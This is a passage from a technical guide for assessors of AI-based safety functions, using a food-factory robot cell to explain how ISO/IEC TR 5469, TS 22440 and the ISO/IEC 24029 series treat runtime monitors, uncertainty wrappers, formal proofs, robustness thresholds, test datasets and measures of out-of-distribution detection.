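In the third arrangement, an AI system plans the arm's movements while a light curtain and a relay stop the arm whenever someone enters. The AI is outside the safety function, but it belongs at level C if it can change the demand rate, which is how often the safety function has to act. For example, if the planner leaves trays close to the curtain, workers would be more likely to reach through it several times an hour, when the designer may have chosen the relay for a few operations a day. Level D requires enough segregation that the AI has no effect on the safety function.

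The provider can also move the AI out of the safety function. TR 5469 mentions this option for systems whose correct outputs are hard to define for testing. A design change separates the risk from the AI, which effectively converts the AI to level C. If the evidence for a learned monitor is weak, an assessor can ask why the provider did not do this. The provider may have a good reason, for example that trays constantly pass through the opening and would keep tripping a light curtain.

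### From properties to acceptance criteria

A provider who puts a monitor in Class II must show which additional methods make it safe enough. Clause 7 organises this work with a "three-stage realization principle". The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. For the food-factory monitor, the developers collect images of the cell, summarise them statistically, and program the monitor to score each new image against the summary.

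At each stage the developers choose desirable properties, break them into topics, select methods for each topic, and derive acceptance criteria. Both Annex B examples include the property "domain shift", which concerns whether the network is operating in conditions like those it was trained in. A topic under it might be steam, the method a test with recorded wash-downs, and the criterion that the monitor stops the arm on at least 95% of the recordings that contain a hidden worker. The criteria then have to fit an overall argument that the risk is acceptable, for example because it is as low as reasonably practicable.

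TR 5469 mentions limits on estimated uncertainty as possible acceptance criteria. It also explains that developers identify and confirm these criteria during development, so a criterion is different from the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. For example, "alarm when the score exceeds 0.8" is a setting, and a file that gives only this setting does not show whether the developers met a criterion with it.

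The worked examples in Annex B do not analyse in detail the properties most relevant to a monitor. The automotive example lists domain shift and confidence, but its detailed analysis deals with specifying the data set and the labels. The warehouse example analyses verifiability and states that the same analysis applies to the other properties. A provider who copies either example will have no analysis of the monitor, so an assessor should ask for one.

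### Backup, limits and voting

Clause 10 states a preference for an architecture that tolerates a failure without loss of safety over one that relies only on improving the AI. It describes three patterns, which a designer can combine. A note states that one is sufficient, but this can only mean that a system does not need all three. Under the same clause, a safety assessment of the whole system determines how reliable each part must be.

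In the backup pattern, a monitor switches control away from the AI when it detects a possible failure. The backup is a simpler function without AI, such as another controller or a power cut. It may perform worse than the AI, since its purpose is safety. The robot cell uses this pattern. The network normally decides whether the arm may move, and the monitor's alarm switches control to the relay. The monitor must detect the problem early enough for the backup to reach a safe state.

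If the monitor itself contains AI, TR 5469 calls for a justification based on how independent the monitor is from the primary system. Full independence is not always possible or even desirable. For example, a monitor that checks whether new images resemble the detector's training images must use those same training images. The provider can still separate the two in other ways, such as by having the monitor work on the raw image or use a humidity sensor. A monitor that takes its measurements from the detector's internal layers will miss steam if those layers do not respond to it.

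Annex A, which interprets the software techniques in IEC 61508-3 for AI, allows the monitor to be conventional or to use another AI method. It distinguishes a monitor on the same computer from one on a separate computer, and suggests considering diversity in hardware and training data. It also mentions graceful degradation when an output becomes less certain. The robot could slow down when the score indicates moderate uncertainty and stop when it indicates high uncertainty. With fewer stops, there would be less temptation to raise the alarm threshold.

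In the supervision pattern, a conventional function restricts what the AI can do. For example, an AI controller might request a speed of 2 m/s for a robot arm, and the supervisor might cut it to 0.5 m/s because a person is nearby. TR 5469 points out that simple limits can be so tight that the AI just imitates the limiter, which defeats the purpose of using AI. Limits on the command can also be too weak for equipment with momentum, because the arm does not stop as soon as its command changes.

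The alternative in clause 10.2.3 comes from control theory. The engineers define a set of states that the equipment cannot leave as long as a conventional controller takes over in time. For an arm that moves straight towards a fence, a simple version uses

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the fence, $v$ is the speed towards it and $a$ is the deceleration that the brakes can guarantee. The fraction is the braking distance, so the arm can stop in time as long as $h$ is not negative. Under full braking, the remaining distance and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, and $h$ stays constant. A supervisor that brakes before $h$ reaches zero therefore keeps the arm off the fence, whatever the AI requests. At 2 m/s with a deceleration of 5 m/s², it has to act at least 0.4 m away, plus an allowance for delay. Such sets tend to be conservative, according to TR 5469, because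 they do not actively bring the equipment back towards safer states.

This works for controllers because engineers can calculate which movements are safe. It works less well for detectors, because "empty" is a permissible output and limiting the output can't reveal a worker standing behind the steam. The supervisor would need its own way to detect people, and if that were reliable, the provider could use it as the safety function without the neural network.

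The redundancy pattern uses several AI components and combines their outputs, for example by voting. Egawa and Mariani presented it in 2022, when TR 5469 was still a draft, as a solution for cases where the designer has neither a backup nor known safe limits. The published text treats it as one of the three options. It recommends combining redundancy with diversity, without which the components can fail together. Diversity can come from different development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors or AI methods.

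Safety also depends on the voting rule. Suppose two camera networks and a radar vote on whether the cell is empty. In steam, both cameras report "empty" and only the radar detects the worker, so a majority vote lets the arm move. A rule that stops the arm whenever any of the three detects a person would have protected the worker, but it would also cause more false alarms. TR 5469 mentions voters and aggregators without discussing which rule suits a stopping function, so an assessor should ask for the rule and test it on the case where the sensor with the best information disagrees with the majority.

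A provider may also argue that its redundant networks have no common cause of failure. TR 5469 suggests supporting this argument with verification and validation, and with simulation that demonstrates the absence of such failures. Simulation can demonstrate this only for the scenes it includes. If the simulator doesn't include steam, the two camera networks may appear independent in simulation but fail together during a wash-down.

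### Where the monitor looks

Clause 10.2.2 covers monitors that examine the AI's input, output or internal state. The reason to examine inputs is to detect OOD data before anyone relies on the model's answer, since an acceptable answer on such data depends on the model's untested ability to generalise.

Simple limits on the input are unlikely to be enough for images. An image consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers, and steam can leave every one within its usual range while changing how they relate to each other. The monitor therefore needs a method suited to properties of the data, such as its number of dimensions and seasonal drift. A series of images can also be abnormal over time even when each image looks normal. Deliberate attacks are harder still to detect, because a change that looks like faint noise can make a deep network misclassify an image.

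A monitor that examines outputs can catch errors on both familiar and unfamiliar images. It compares the output with a known boundary or another model's prediction. For example, the detector misses the worker in grey crouching by the grey cabinet, but still gives a high score. If the detector had detected the worker walking in, an output monitor can flag that a person disappeared from the middle of the cell without passing the door. The monitor misses the error if the detector never detected the worker at all.

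Where conventional methods cannot describe normal outputs, developers can train the monitor. TR 5469 gives the example of a simpler second network that learns from the main network's outputs and from labelled data to predict how reliable each output is. The second network may also be unreliable, so the assessor needs results from testing both networks together on cases where the main network is wrong.

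Internal monitoring uses the strength of activations inside the network, or measures of uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network represents uncertainty explicitly by learning a range of plausible values for its parameters. Approximations that need less computation include comparing several networks, or running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout). The softmax score needs the least computation. It converts a network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If the raw scores are 8 for "empty" and 2 for "person", softmax gives 99.8% and 0.2% whatever the camera is looking at, and it has no output for "neither" or "can't see".

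This helps to explain the clause's warning about confident wrong outputs. They occur at the edges of the training data, but according to TR 5469, small disturbances to familiar inputs can also produce them. The report considers confidence useful after careful calibration to a probability, but an assessor should ask which images the provider used for the calibration, because a score calibrated on images taken in dry conditions may not be a probability in steam.

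### Uncertainty wrappers

TR 5469 mentions uncertainty wrappers in one sentence, as a way to evaluate the quality of a decision, either automatically or for a person who decides whether to accept it. It refers to work by Kläs, Adler and colleagues. A wrapper is a separate component around an existing model. It leaves the model's output unchanged and adds an estimate of how likely that output is to be wrong in the current situation.

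To build one, the developers first list conditions that make the task harder and that the system can measure in use, such as humidity, light level and dirt on the lens. They run the model on labelled images and record its errors. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits on these conditions, then divides the images into groups with different error rates. The developers estimate each group's error rate on a separate set of labelled images. They use an upper confidence limit instead of the raw rate, so that a group with few images gets a more cautious estimate.

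Suppose 4,000 images in dry air contain 8 errors and 400 images in humid air contain 12. The observed error rates are 0.2% and 3%, and their upper limits at 95% confidence are about 0.36% and 4.8%. In use, a humidity sensor assigns each new image to a group, and the wrapper attaches that group's upper limit to the network's output. If the maximum error rate in the safety argument is 1%, the arm runs in dry air and stops in humid air.

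These estimates are valid only in situations like those in the labelled images, so the wrapper also estimates whether the system is still inside its intended domain. A simple way to combine the two parts is

$$u=1-(1-u_q)\,p_s$$

where $u_q$ is the error estimate for the group and $p_s$ is the probability that the situation is inside the domain. The formula cautiously treats every output outside the domain as wrong. With $u_q=0.36\%$ and $p_s=98\%$, the total is about 2.4%, which exceeds the 1% limit and stops the arm even in dry air.

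An assessor can read a wrapper's groups and check the counts behind each estimate, and the method works even when the provider bought the network and cannot inspect it. The main weakness is that every image in a group gets the same estimate. The crouching worker in grey is in dry air, so the wrapper gives that image the same 0.36% as every other image in its group. It could do better only if the developers had included clothing colour, or something similar, among the conditions.

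The assessor should also ask what the provider counted as an error. If "error" includes both missed workers and false detections, many harmless mistakes can hide a change in the dangerous ones. For a stopping function, the useful figure is the share of images containing a worker that the network reported as "empty".

### Four questions about any monitor

Clause 10.2.2 lists four points for developing monitors: the faults to detect, how those faults appear at runtime, the performance benchmarks, and the interventions. Each can be phrased as a question. The answers in the table are invented, but they have the kind of detail an assessor can check.

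| Point | Question to the provider | A checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Types of fault | Which hazardous errors should the monitor catch, and what handles the others? | "It catches workers hidden by steam. A floor mat that senses weight covers workers who blend into the background." |
| Signs at runtime | What changes when the fault occurs, and does it change every time? | "Contrast falls. It fell in all 30 recorded wash-downs, including those with thin steam." |
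| Benchmarks | How does the monitor compare with simpler alternatives on the same data? | "It missed 4% of the hidden workers in steam set B. A fixed humidity limit missed 11%." |
| Interventions | What happens after an alarm, and can the response cause harm? | "The relay cuts the power, and a brake holds the arm so that it cannot drop a tray." |

If the simpler alternative, the humidity limit, had missed only 3%, the learned monitor would be hard to justify because it would be both worse and harder to verify. The point about interventions also covers the "potential hazards invoked", which could mean hazards from the fault or from the response, so it is sensible to ask about both. Elsewhere, TR 5469 gives an example of a response that makes matters worse, in which an automated car slows down for black ice and the driver takes over because the caution seems unnecessary.

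The clause does not specify a metric, a threshold or a number of test cases for a monitor. The chapter on testing in TR 5469 links the size of a test database for human detection to target failure rates and confidence intervals, but leaves the figures to the developer. An assessor can therefore cite TR 5469 to ask for a miss rate, but cannot cite it as grounds for rejecting a rate of 7%.

### The successor, TS 22440

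TS 22440, the technical specification that ISO and IEC are preparing, can contain requirements. The British standards body BSI's notice of the original proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, describes a single document with both requirements and guidance. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* ends on 6 May 2024, the day the committee registered three separate parts, with requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and examples in part 3.

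In June 2026, two months after the comment period on part 3 closed, IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed that part at the same stage. For part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* records that a German project started in February 2025 and states that users should apply the document together with functional-safety standards. A committee draft can still change considerably, so an assessor who finds TS 22440 cited in a provider's file should ask for the part, draft and date.

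The public descriptions include architectures, AI within a safety-related function, and non-AI safety functions that protect a system containing AI, so all three arrangements in the robot cell fall within the scope. The descriptions do not mention runtime monitors or reject options. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* says the series will present potential solutions and best practices as well as problems. A joint working group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series.

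exida, a functional-safety certification firm, acknowledges in the abstract of a talk that the work is taking longer than expected, and asks whether the proposed methods are adequate or crucial ones are still missing. The question is fair for monitors, because some popular detection methods have performed poorly in tests.

IEC 61508 is also under revision, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gave early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. According to the IEC summary of changes to part 1, the scope will clarify the position of AI, but the related requirements cover only the hazard and risk analysis, and the text refers to external guidance for the rest. If detailed requirements for a learned monitor appear, they are therefore more likely to come from part 1 of TS 22440 than from IEC 61508.

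## Setting robustness goals and test data with the ISO/IEC 24029 series

Once an assessor knows how much depends on the monitor, the next step is to check what the provider tested it against. TR 5469 leaves the goals and test data largely to the developer, while the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers both in more detail. The draft of its third part also describes how to assess a system that hands control to a person when an input is unfamiliar.

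### The three parts and their status

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series is a technical report that gives an overview of methods (ISO/IEC, 2021). Part 2 is a full international standard on formal methods, which use mathematical proof (ISO/IEC, 2023). Part 3 covers statistical methods and is a draft dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

Voting on the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 closed on 28 April 2026, according to Serbia's national catalogue. In June, ISO/IEC still listed part 3 as under development. A July list from Portail Qualité includes the "24029 series" among published standards, but it does not separate the parts, so it is weak evidence that part 3 has been published. The draft often uses the word "shall", but its requirements are not binding before publication.

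Europe has adopted only part 1. It seems to have planned to adopt part 2, which ISO and IEC prepared in collaboration with JTC 21. BSI's *Draft BS ENISO/IEC 24029-2* (2022) had the "EN" prefix of a European standard, but the final British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* (2023), does not. The last recorded step for the European project, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, is a preliminary review that closed in January 2023. The British enquiry draft of part 3, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), has no "EN" prefix either. A provider can use all three parts as sources of good practice, but none of them gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

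### Stating a goal that a test can fail

The workflow in Part 1 starts with the robustness goal and its metrics, then moves to planning, running and interpreting the tests. If the tests miss their objective, the provider returns to an earlier step, for instance to add a goal or change a metric. This is sensible engineering, but it also lets a provider replace a metric that gave a bad result with one that gave a better result. An assessor can check for this by asking for earlier versions of the test plan.

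ISO/IEC give robustness to inputs dissimilar to the training inputs as an example of a goal that is too vague. A network could meet this goal completely or not at all, depending on which dissimilar inputs the tester picks. For the food-factory robot, a usable goal would name the disturbance (steam from the wash-down), its range (from a light haze to the point where a person can no longer see the back wall), and the required result (the arm stops whenever a worker is in the cell).

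The report sorts methods into three families, with a different question for each when conditions change. With statistical methods, the tester asks how much the measured performance changes. With formal methods, the tester asks whether the new conditions are still within the domain where the proof holds. With empirical methods, which rely on observation and expert judgement, the tester asks whether the behaviour is still satisfactory in other scenarios. The formal question is most relevant to a runtime monitor because it must be answered again for every new image.

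Part 1 also comes close to describing a monitor. It notes that deep networks have built-in errors that are hard to fix, but that a system can signal a problem when it receives an input pattern that testing has linked to an error. Such a system could flag steam if the testers had considered it, but it gives no protection against patterns that nobody found.

### What a formal proof establishes

A formal method treats the network as a mathematical function and checks whether a property is true for every input in a stated range. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

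Take a detector so small that it looks at only two points in the image. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of a worker's overalls and $x_2$ the brightness of the floor beside them, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The detector computes

$$s=4x_1-2x_2-1$$

and reports "person" when $s$ is above zero. In one test image of a worker, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.3$, so $s=0.8$ and the detector is right. The property to prove is that it still reports "person" if each brightness changes by up to 0.1.

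The score falls when $x_1$ falls and when $x_2$ rises, so the worst case is $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.4$. There $s=0.2$, which is above zero. This proves the property for every image in the range, including those nobody has taken, which ordinary testing could not do. If the engineers widen the range to 0.15, the worst case becomes $x_1=x_2=0.45$ with $s=-0.1$, and the method returns that image as a counterexample.

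Now steam turns both points the same grey, at 0.4. The score is $-0.2$ and the detector reports "empty". The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this image, because $x_1$ has changed by 0.2.

Real networks are nonlinear and have many layers, so finding the worst case is much harder. One technique, abstract interpretation, tracks ranges of values through the network instead of exact values. These ranges can be wider than necessary. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, then $a-a$ is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each term gives a range from $-1$ to 1. When these overestimates build up over many layers, the method may be unable to prove a property that is true, and the result is inconclusive.

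The example is what part 2 calls a local property, because it concerns only inputs close to one test image. The standard's example is a picture of a car that the network must still label "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A global property holds for all possible inputs. BSI's project proposal said that formal methods can prove properties over whole domains, not just for isolated inputs. The finished standard claims less. It says that local properties are more common because they are easier to specify, and that a guarantee for one test image does not extend to the next. A file that reports "formally verified robustness" could rest on 50 proofs, each covering only inputs close to one image, so the assessor should ask how many images the provider chose and how it chose them.

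A proof of stability also does not show that the output is right. For the crouching worker in grey, the network outputs "empty" with high confidence, and an engineer could probably prove that it keeps doing so under small changes in brightness. ISO/IEC (2023) partly address this, because a stability criterion relies on prior knowledge of the expected output. The criterion must also state at least the input range, the output range and the expected property.

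### What the proof leaves to the monitor

If the safety argument includes a proof, the system needs a way to check during operation that the proof still applies. Part 2 does not require a runtime monitor, but an assessor could reasonably ask who or what does this check.

How hard it is to check at runtime whether a proof covers an input depends on the kind of input. Part 2 mentions air traffic collision avoidance as a case where each input has a meaning. If a proof covers, say, closing speeds from 0 to 300 m/s, a single line of conventional code can raise an alarm at 301 m/s. Individual pixels have no such meaning, and a live image from the robot cell will almost never lie within 0.1 of a test image at every pixel, if only because the worker is standing somewhere else. A monitor that enforced the local proof literally would therefore stop the arm almost all the time.

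The practical alternative is to describe the domain by attributes of the environment, which part 2 requires the provider to define clearly. Its face-capture example includes faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% of the face visible, and performance that degrades once the view is more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. These limits are good for choosing test images but flawed for runtime monitoring, because a system can measure the size of a face only after finding it. Similarly, checking at runtime that at least 70% of the worker is visible is no use when steam hides the worker from the only camera.

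Humidity, light level and dirt on the lens don't have this problem, because other sensors or simple image statistics can measure them whether or not anyone is in view. An assessor can ask how the system measures each attribute on the provider's list during use. If the system doesn't measure an attribute, nothing checks that part of the domain. Even when every attribute is in range, the local proofs cover only inputs close to their test images, so the provider needs statistical evidence for the inputs in between.

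### In-domain and OOD robustness

The draft of part 3 distinguishes in-domain robustness, which concerns unusual conditions inside the intended domain, such as outliers and rare events, from OOD robustness, which concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside it. The draft's running example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise and rare loanwords test its in-domain robustness, and Austrian German tests its OOD robustness.

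If the intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, a group that is 80% male is also an OOD concern, even though each voice may be familiar. A monitor that judges one input at a time can't detect this shift. It would need to keep statistics over many inputs.

This distinction ties "OOD" to the intended domain, not to the training data. Steam in the robot cell is therefore an in-domain condition if the manual allows the daily wash-down, however few steamy images the developers trained on. The draft even describes shifts away from the training data under its heading "In-domain robustness assessment". A provider could therefore truthfully report good OOD robustness without having tested the wash-down at all. The draft requires providers to document the intended domain, which of the two kinds they are assessing, and the unusual conditions or alternative domains they considered.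 That list tells an assessor more than the label does. (Titles are also the safer way to cite the draft's clauses, because the numbering in the public web copy does not match its own cross-references.)

### Handing control to an operator

A system can also be robust, in the draft's sense, without getting difficult inputs right. Under "Robustness properties measurable using statistical methods", ISO/IEC allow robustness through organisational as well as technical measures, such as accurately detecting a disturbance and then handing over to an operator. When a system relies on such a handover, the assessment can target its ability to detect OOD inputs, according to the clause "Other considerations that contribute to robustness assessment".

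This is the most useful passage in the series for a provider with a runtime monitor. Under it, a network that fails in steam can be part of a robust system, provided something detects the steam and someone takes over. It also justifies measuring detection performance in a robustness assessment, though the draft specifies no metric or minimum value.

A provider might overlook some limits of the passage. It mentions an operator, whereas the fallback in the robot cell is a relay. Treating an automatic stop the same way seems reasonable but goes beyond the text. The passage describes OOD detection as flagging inputs that are "completely out of" the system's input distribution, which fits dense steam better than a light haze. It also doesn't cover whether the operator can respond in time.

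The bigger risk is that a provider reads "can" as permission to test the detector alone. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector and showed that errors on familiar images would remain. The error on the crouching worker is of this kind. An assessor should ask for results showing both how reliably the monitor detects the conditions that trigger the handover and how often the network is wrong when the monitor raises no alarm.

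### Fixing thresholds before the test

The draft of part 3 requires providers to specify their robustness objectives and metrics at the start of a project. They must also define thresholds and justify them in the documentation. For the main assessment methods, they must set the threshold before the assessment, taking into account the task, the domain, the use case and existing good practice. Article 9 of the AI Act has a similar rule on metrics and thresholds, but the draft gives more detail on how to choose a threshold.

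As an exception, a provider who sets no threshold at the start must set one during design and development, considering a baseline evaluation of the system's performance. A provider may delay in good faith, since nobody knows in advance how well a new kind of monitor will work. But if the baseline uses the same steamy images as the final test, the provider has set the threshold already knowing how the system performs on those images. The assessor can compare dates and check that the two sets of images are different.

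The draft also requires the provider to compare robustness in each part of the domain with a threshold set for that part. Suppose a test has 4,800 dry images with 48 failures and 200 steamy images with 32 failures. The overall failure rate is 1.6%, which would pass a 2% limit, but the rate in steam is 16%. Comparing the steam results with a separate threshold reveals this, and so would a requirement to test disturbances separately whenever possible.

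Testers must also evaluate meaningful combinations of disturbances. Steam at night may be worse than either steam or darkness alone. Five disturbances give ten pairs, so a provider will want to leave some out, and the assessor can ask why it considered those pairs not meaningful.

Moving the network to different hardware can change its numerical precision, and the draft recommends checking that the change does not violate the thresholds. This check is important for monitors. If the engineers tuned an alarm threshold of 0.80 on a workstation and the robot's smaller chip rounds calculations more coarsely, an image that scored 0.81 on the workstation might score 0.79 on the robot and not trigger the alarm.

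### Three kinds of test data

Providers must document and justify how they designed their datasets and obtained the data, including the selection criteria and any software that generated or altered images. The draft distinguishes three types of dataset.

| Type | What it contains | Example from the robot cell | What an assessor might question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common dataset | Inputs representative of a given domain, often with automatic alterations | Ordinary images of the cell, to which software adds artificial steam | Does the artificial steam look like real steam? |
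| Instance-level contrastive data | Pairs that differ only in the condition under test | A mannequin photographed before and after someone opens the steam valve | Did anything else change between the two photographs? |
| Set-level contrastive data | A normal set and an abnormal set, possibly of different sizes and origins | 2,000 images from dry shifts and 400 from wash-downs | Do the two sets differ in other ways? |

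The last question matters a great deal for monitors. If the factory does its wash-downs at night, all 400 steamy images will have night lighting. A monitor that has learned to recognise the lighting would separate the two sets perfectly but miss steam in daylight. The draft requires the condition under test to be the main difference between the sets, but it allows other differences. A good check is to add dry images taken at night. If the monitor raises an alarm on those too, it was probably responding to the lighting.

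Pairs avoid most of this, and they suit what the draft calls targeted assessment, in which the tester measures the share of cases that fail a specific test. The provider has to define failure carefully. Suppose each of 200 pairs shows a mannequin in a dry image and a steamy one, and the network reports "person" on all the dry images. On the steamy images, it still reports "person" in 150 cases, the monitor stops the arm in 42, and the network reports "empty" with no alarm in 8. The draft defines stability as an unchanged output, so 50 pairs (25%) fail under that definition. If the expected behaviour is "report a person or stop", only 8 (4%) fail. The second definition fits a safety function better, and the draft lets providers specify the expected behaviour in advance. This definition also requires a test on empty cells, because a monitor that stopped the arm for every image would pass the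 mannequin test.

### How rejections count

The draft's rule for performance drops has no such flexibility. The tester measures performance on in-domain data and on out-of-domain data and takes the difference. If the drop is smaller than the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust". The rule does not specify what to do with inputs that the system rejects.

Suppose a system answers 90% of in-domain inputs correctly and rejects none of them. On 1,000 OOD inputs, it rejects 400 and answers 600, and 510 of those answers (85%) are correct.

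| Treatment of rejections | OOD accuracy | Drop from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 510 of 600, or 85% | 5 points |
| Count them as errors | 510 of 1,000, or 51% | 39 points |
| Count them as correct | 910 of 1,000, or 91% | None; a gain of 1 point |

With a threshold of 10 points, the system passes under two of these treatments and fails under the third, although it behaves the same way in all three. A provider can therefore determine whether the system passes by choosing the treatment after the test.

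None of the three works well as a general rule. If the tester ignores rejections, a system can pass by answering only the ten easiest inputs. Counting rejections as correct is even more generous, since a system that rejects everything scores 100%. Counting them as errors gives the monitor no credit for preventing wrong answers and penalises it for rejecting inputs the network would have got right. Without the monitor, the network might have got 100 of the 400 rejected inputs right, for an accuracy of 61% and a drop of 29 points. In that case, the monitor prevents 300 wrong answers, but this rule makes the system look 10 points less robust than it would without the monitor.

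The right treatment also depends on what follows a rejection. A stopped robot arm costs some production. An unanswered query in an emergency room could cost much more. So the standard probably shouldn't prescribe one treatment for everyone, but it could require the provider to choose in advance and to report the two quantities that a single accuracy figure mixes up. These are coverage, the share of inputs on which the system gives an output, and selective risk, the error rate among those outputs. Wording such as this would close the gap:

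> If the system can withhold an output, the organisation shall state before the assessment how withheld outputs count in the results, and shall set thresholds for coverage and selective risk. It shall report both measures for each dataset.

In the example, coverage falls from 100% to 60% and selective risk rises from 10% to 15%. A provider who had set limits of 50% coverage and 12% selective risk on OOD data would fail because the system still answers too many inputs incorrectly. Until the text changes, an assessor can ask for the same two figures while making clear that the draft does not require them.

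### Low uncertainty as a sign of robustness

The other weak point is in the draft's clause "Assessment through statistical reliability engineering", which describes two measures of uncertainty. Shannon entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probability over the possible answers:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

With two possible answers, the entropy $H$ is 1 bit when the network assigns each a probability of 50%, and 0 when it assigns one a probability of 100%. Monte Carlo dropout measures how much the results vary when the network runs repeatedly with random parts switched off. According to the draft, lower entropy across all predictions suggests greater robustness, and a model counts as robust if its dropout variance is low and its predictions are fairly stable for most inputs.

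Both measures describe how confident the network is in its answer. In this invented example, the network strongly favored the wrong answer across five dropout runs on each of two scenes from the robot cell.

| Scene | "Person" scores in five runs | Average | Output | Entropy of the average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in grey crouching by a grey cabinet | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.02 | "Empty" (wrong) | 0.14 bits | 0.006 |
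| Worker half behind the door frame | 0.45, 0.70, 0.55, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.60 | "Person" (right) | 0.97 bits | 0.13 |

Dropout doesn't help with the crouching worker because all five runs use weights learned from the same images. If the network didn't learn to tell grey overalls from a grey cabinet from those images, switching off a few of its parts at random won't give it that ability. TR 5469 warns about confident errors of this kind, so the two documents are in tension.

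In an extreme case, a broken network might output "empty" with a probability of 100% whatever the camera shows. Its entropy and dropout variance would both be zero. If 90% of the images in both the dry and the steamy test sets show an empty cell, its accuracy is 90% on each, so its performance drop is zero and it also passes the performance-drop rule.

These passages describe examples and impose no requirements. The pass rule in the same clause uses a better measure, the estimated probability that the network violates a stated robustness property. High entropy is still a reasonable trigger for an alarm, and the draft notes that engineers can use Monte Carlo dropout while the system is operating. It warns about the computation required and suggests using fewer runs, faster hardware or dropout in selected layers. The delay matters for a robot: 50 runs of 8 milliseconds each take 0.4 seconds,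 in which an arm moving at 2 m/s travels 0.8 m. Fewer runs save time but give a rougher estimate of the variance, so the provider should test the monitor with the number of runs it will use in operation.

The mistake is to infer from silence that all is well. The draft could prevent it with two sentences:

> The organisation shall not treat low entropy or low variance alone as evidence of robustness. It shall report how many errors on labelled data from normal and abnormal conditions fall below the alarm threshold.

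With an alarm threshold of 0.5 bits, the monitor in the example would stop the arm for the worker at the door, whom the network had already found, but let it move towards the worker by the cabinet. Because of the second sentence, the provider's file would record that error, and an assessor could ask what else protects the worker by the cabinet.

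## Measuring how well a monitor detects errors and unfamiliar inputs

With an alarm threshold of 0.5 bits, the entropy monitor let the arm move towards the worker by the cabinet because the image scored only 0.14 bits. The provider could catch that error too by lowering the threshold to 0.1 bits. But many images of an empty cell might also score above 0.1, and then the arm would keep stopping unnecessarily. How low the provider can set the threshold depends on how well the score separates images that should raise an alarm from those that should not.

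### How monitors compute a score

The cheapest monitor reuses the network's own output. If the network gives raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ to its $K$ possible answers, softmax turns them into

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when the largest $p_k$ is too small. This needs no extra training, and it works even if the provider bought the network and can read only its outputs. But it can be confident about an input that fits none of the known answers. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with pictures of striped patterns that belong to none of those classes. The networks were about as confident on the stripes as on familiar photographs.

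A distance monitor works on the network's features, which are the numbers in one of its last layers that summarise the image. The developers compute the average features $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much the features usually vary and which ones vary together. For a new image with features $\phi(x)$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

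$$d^2(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each difference relative to the usual spread. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, a difference of 1 adds 0.25 to $d^2$ in the first feature and 100 in the second.

This monitor needs statistics from the training images and access to the network's internal layers. It fails when the network has learned no feature that distinguishes the unfamiliar input from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the distance separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance. Using only the most informative features improved detection, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse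 for others. A provider who selects features that react to steam may therefore make the monitor worse at detecting a dirty lens.

An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train from different random starting points, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains. With $M$ networks and entropy $H$, their disagreement is

$$D(x)=H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p^{(m)}\right)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

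If one network gives "person" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both networks give 0.5, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero, because both make the same uncertain prediction.

In theory, disagreement among the networks in an ensemble should reveal unfamiliar images, and doubt shared by all of them should reveal ambiguous ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, looked for this difference using Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation, and did not find it. An ensemble of five networks needs roughly five times the computation of a single network, and all five can still fail together in steam.

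The remaining option is a separate model that learns to predict when the main network is wrong. ConfidNet, one such monitor, estimates the probability that the main network assigns to the correct answer. It needs examples of mistakes to learn from, and an accurate network makes few on its training images. Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet with the plain softmax score by measuring the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all rejection thresholds. ConfidNet lowered this average from 1.0% to 0.5% on tissue slides but raised it from 6.2% to 14.3% on wildlife-camera photographs.

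Developers can also train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but the monitor may then recognise only inputs similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class but did badly with hamsters and mice.

### Measures with and without a threshold

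Let $s(x)$ be a score that rises with suspicion, such as one minus the largest softmax probability, and let the monitor raise an alarm when $s(x)\ge t$. The miss rate $M$ and the false alarm rate $F$ at threshold $t$ are

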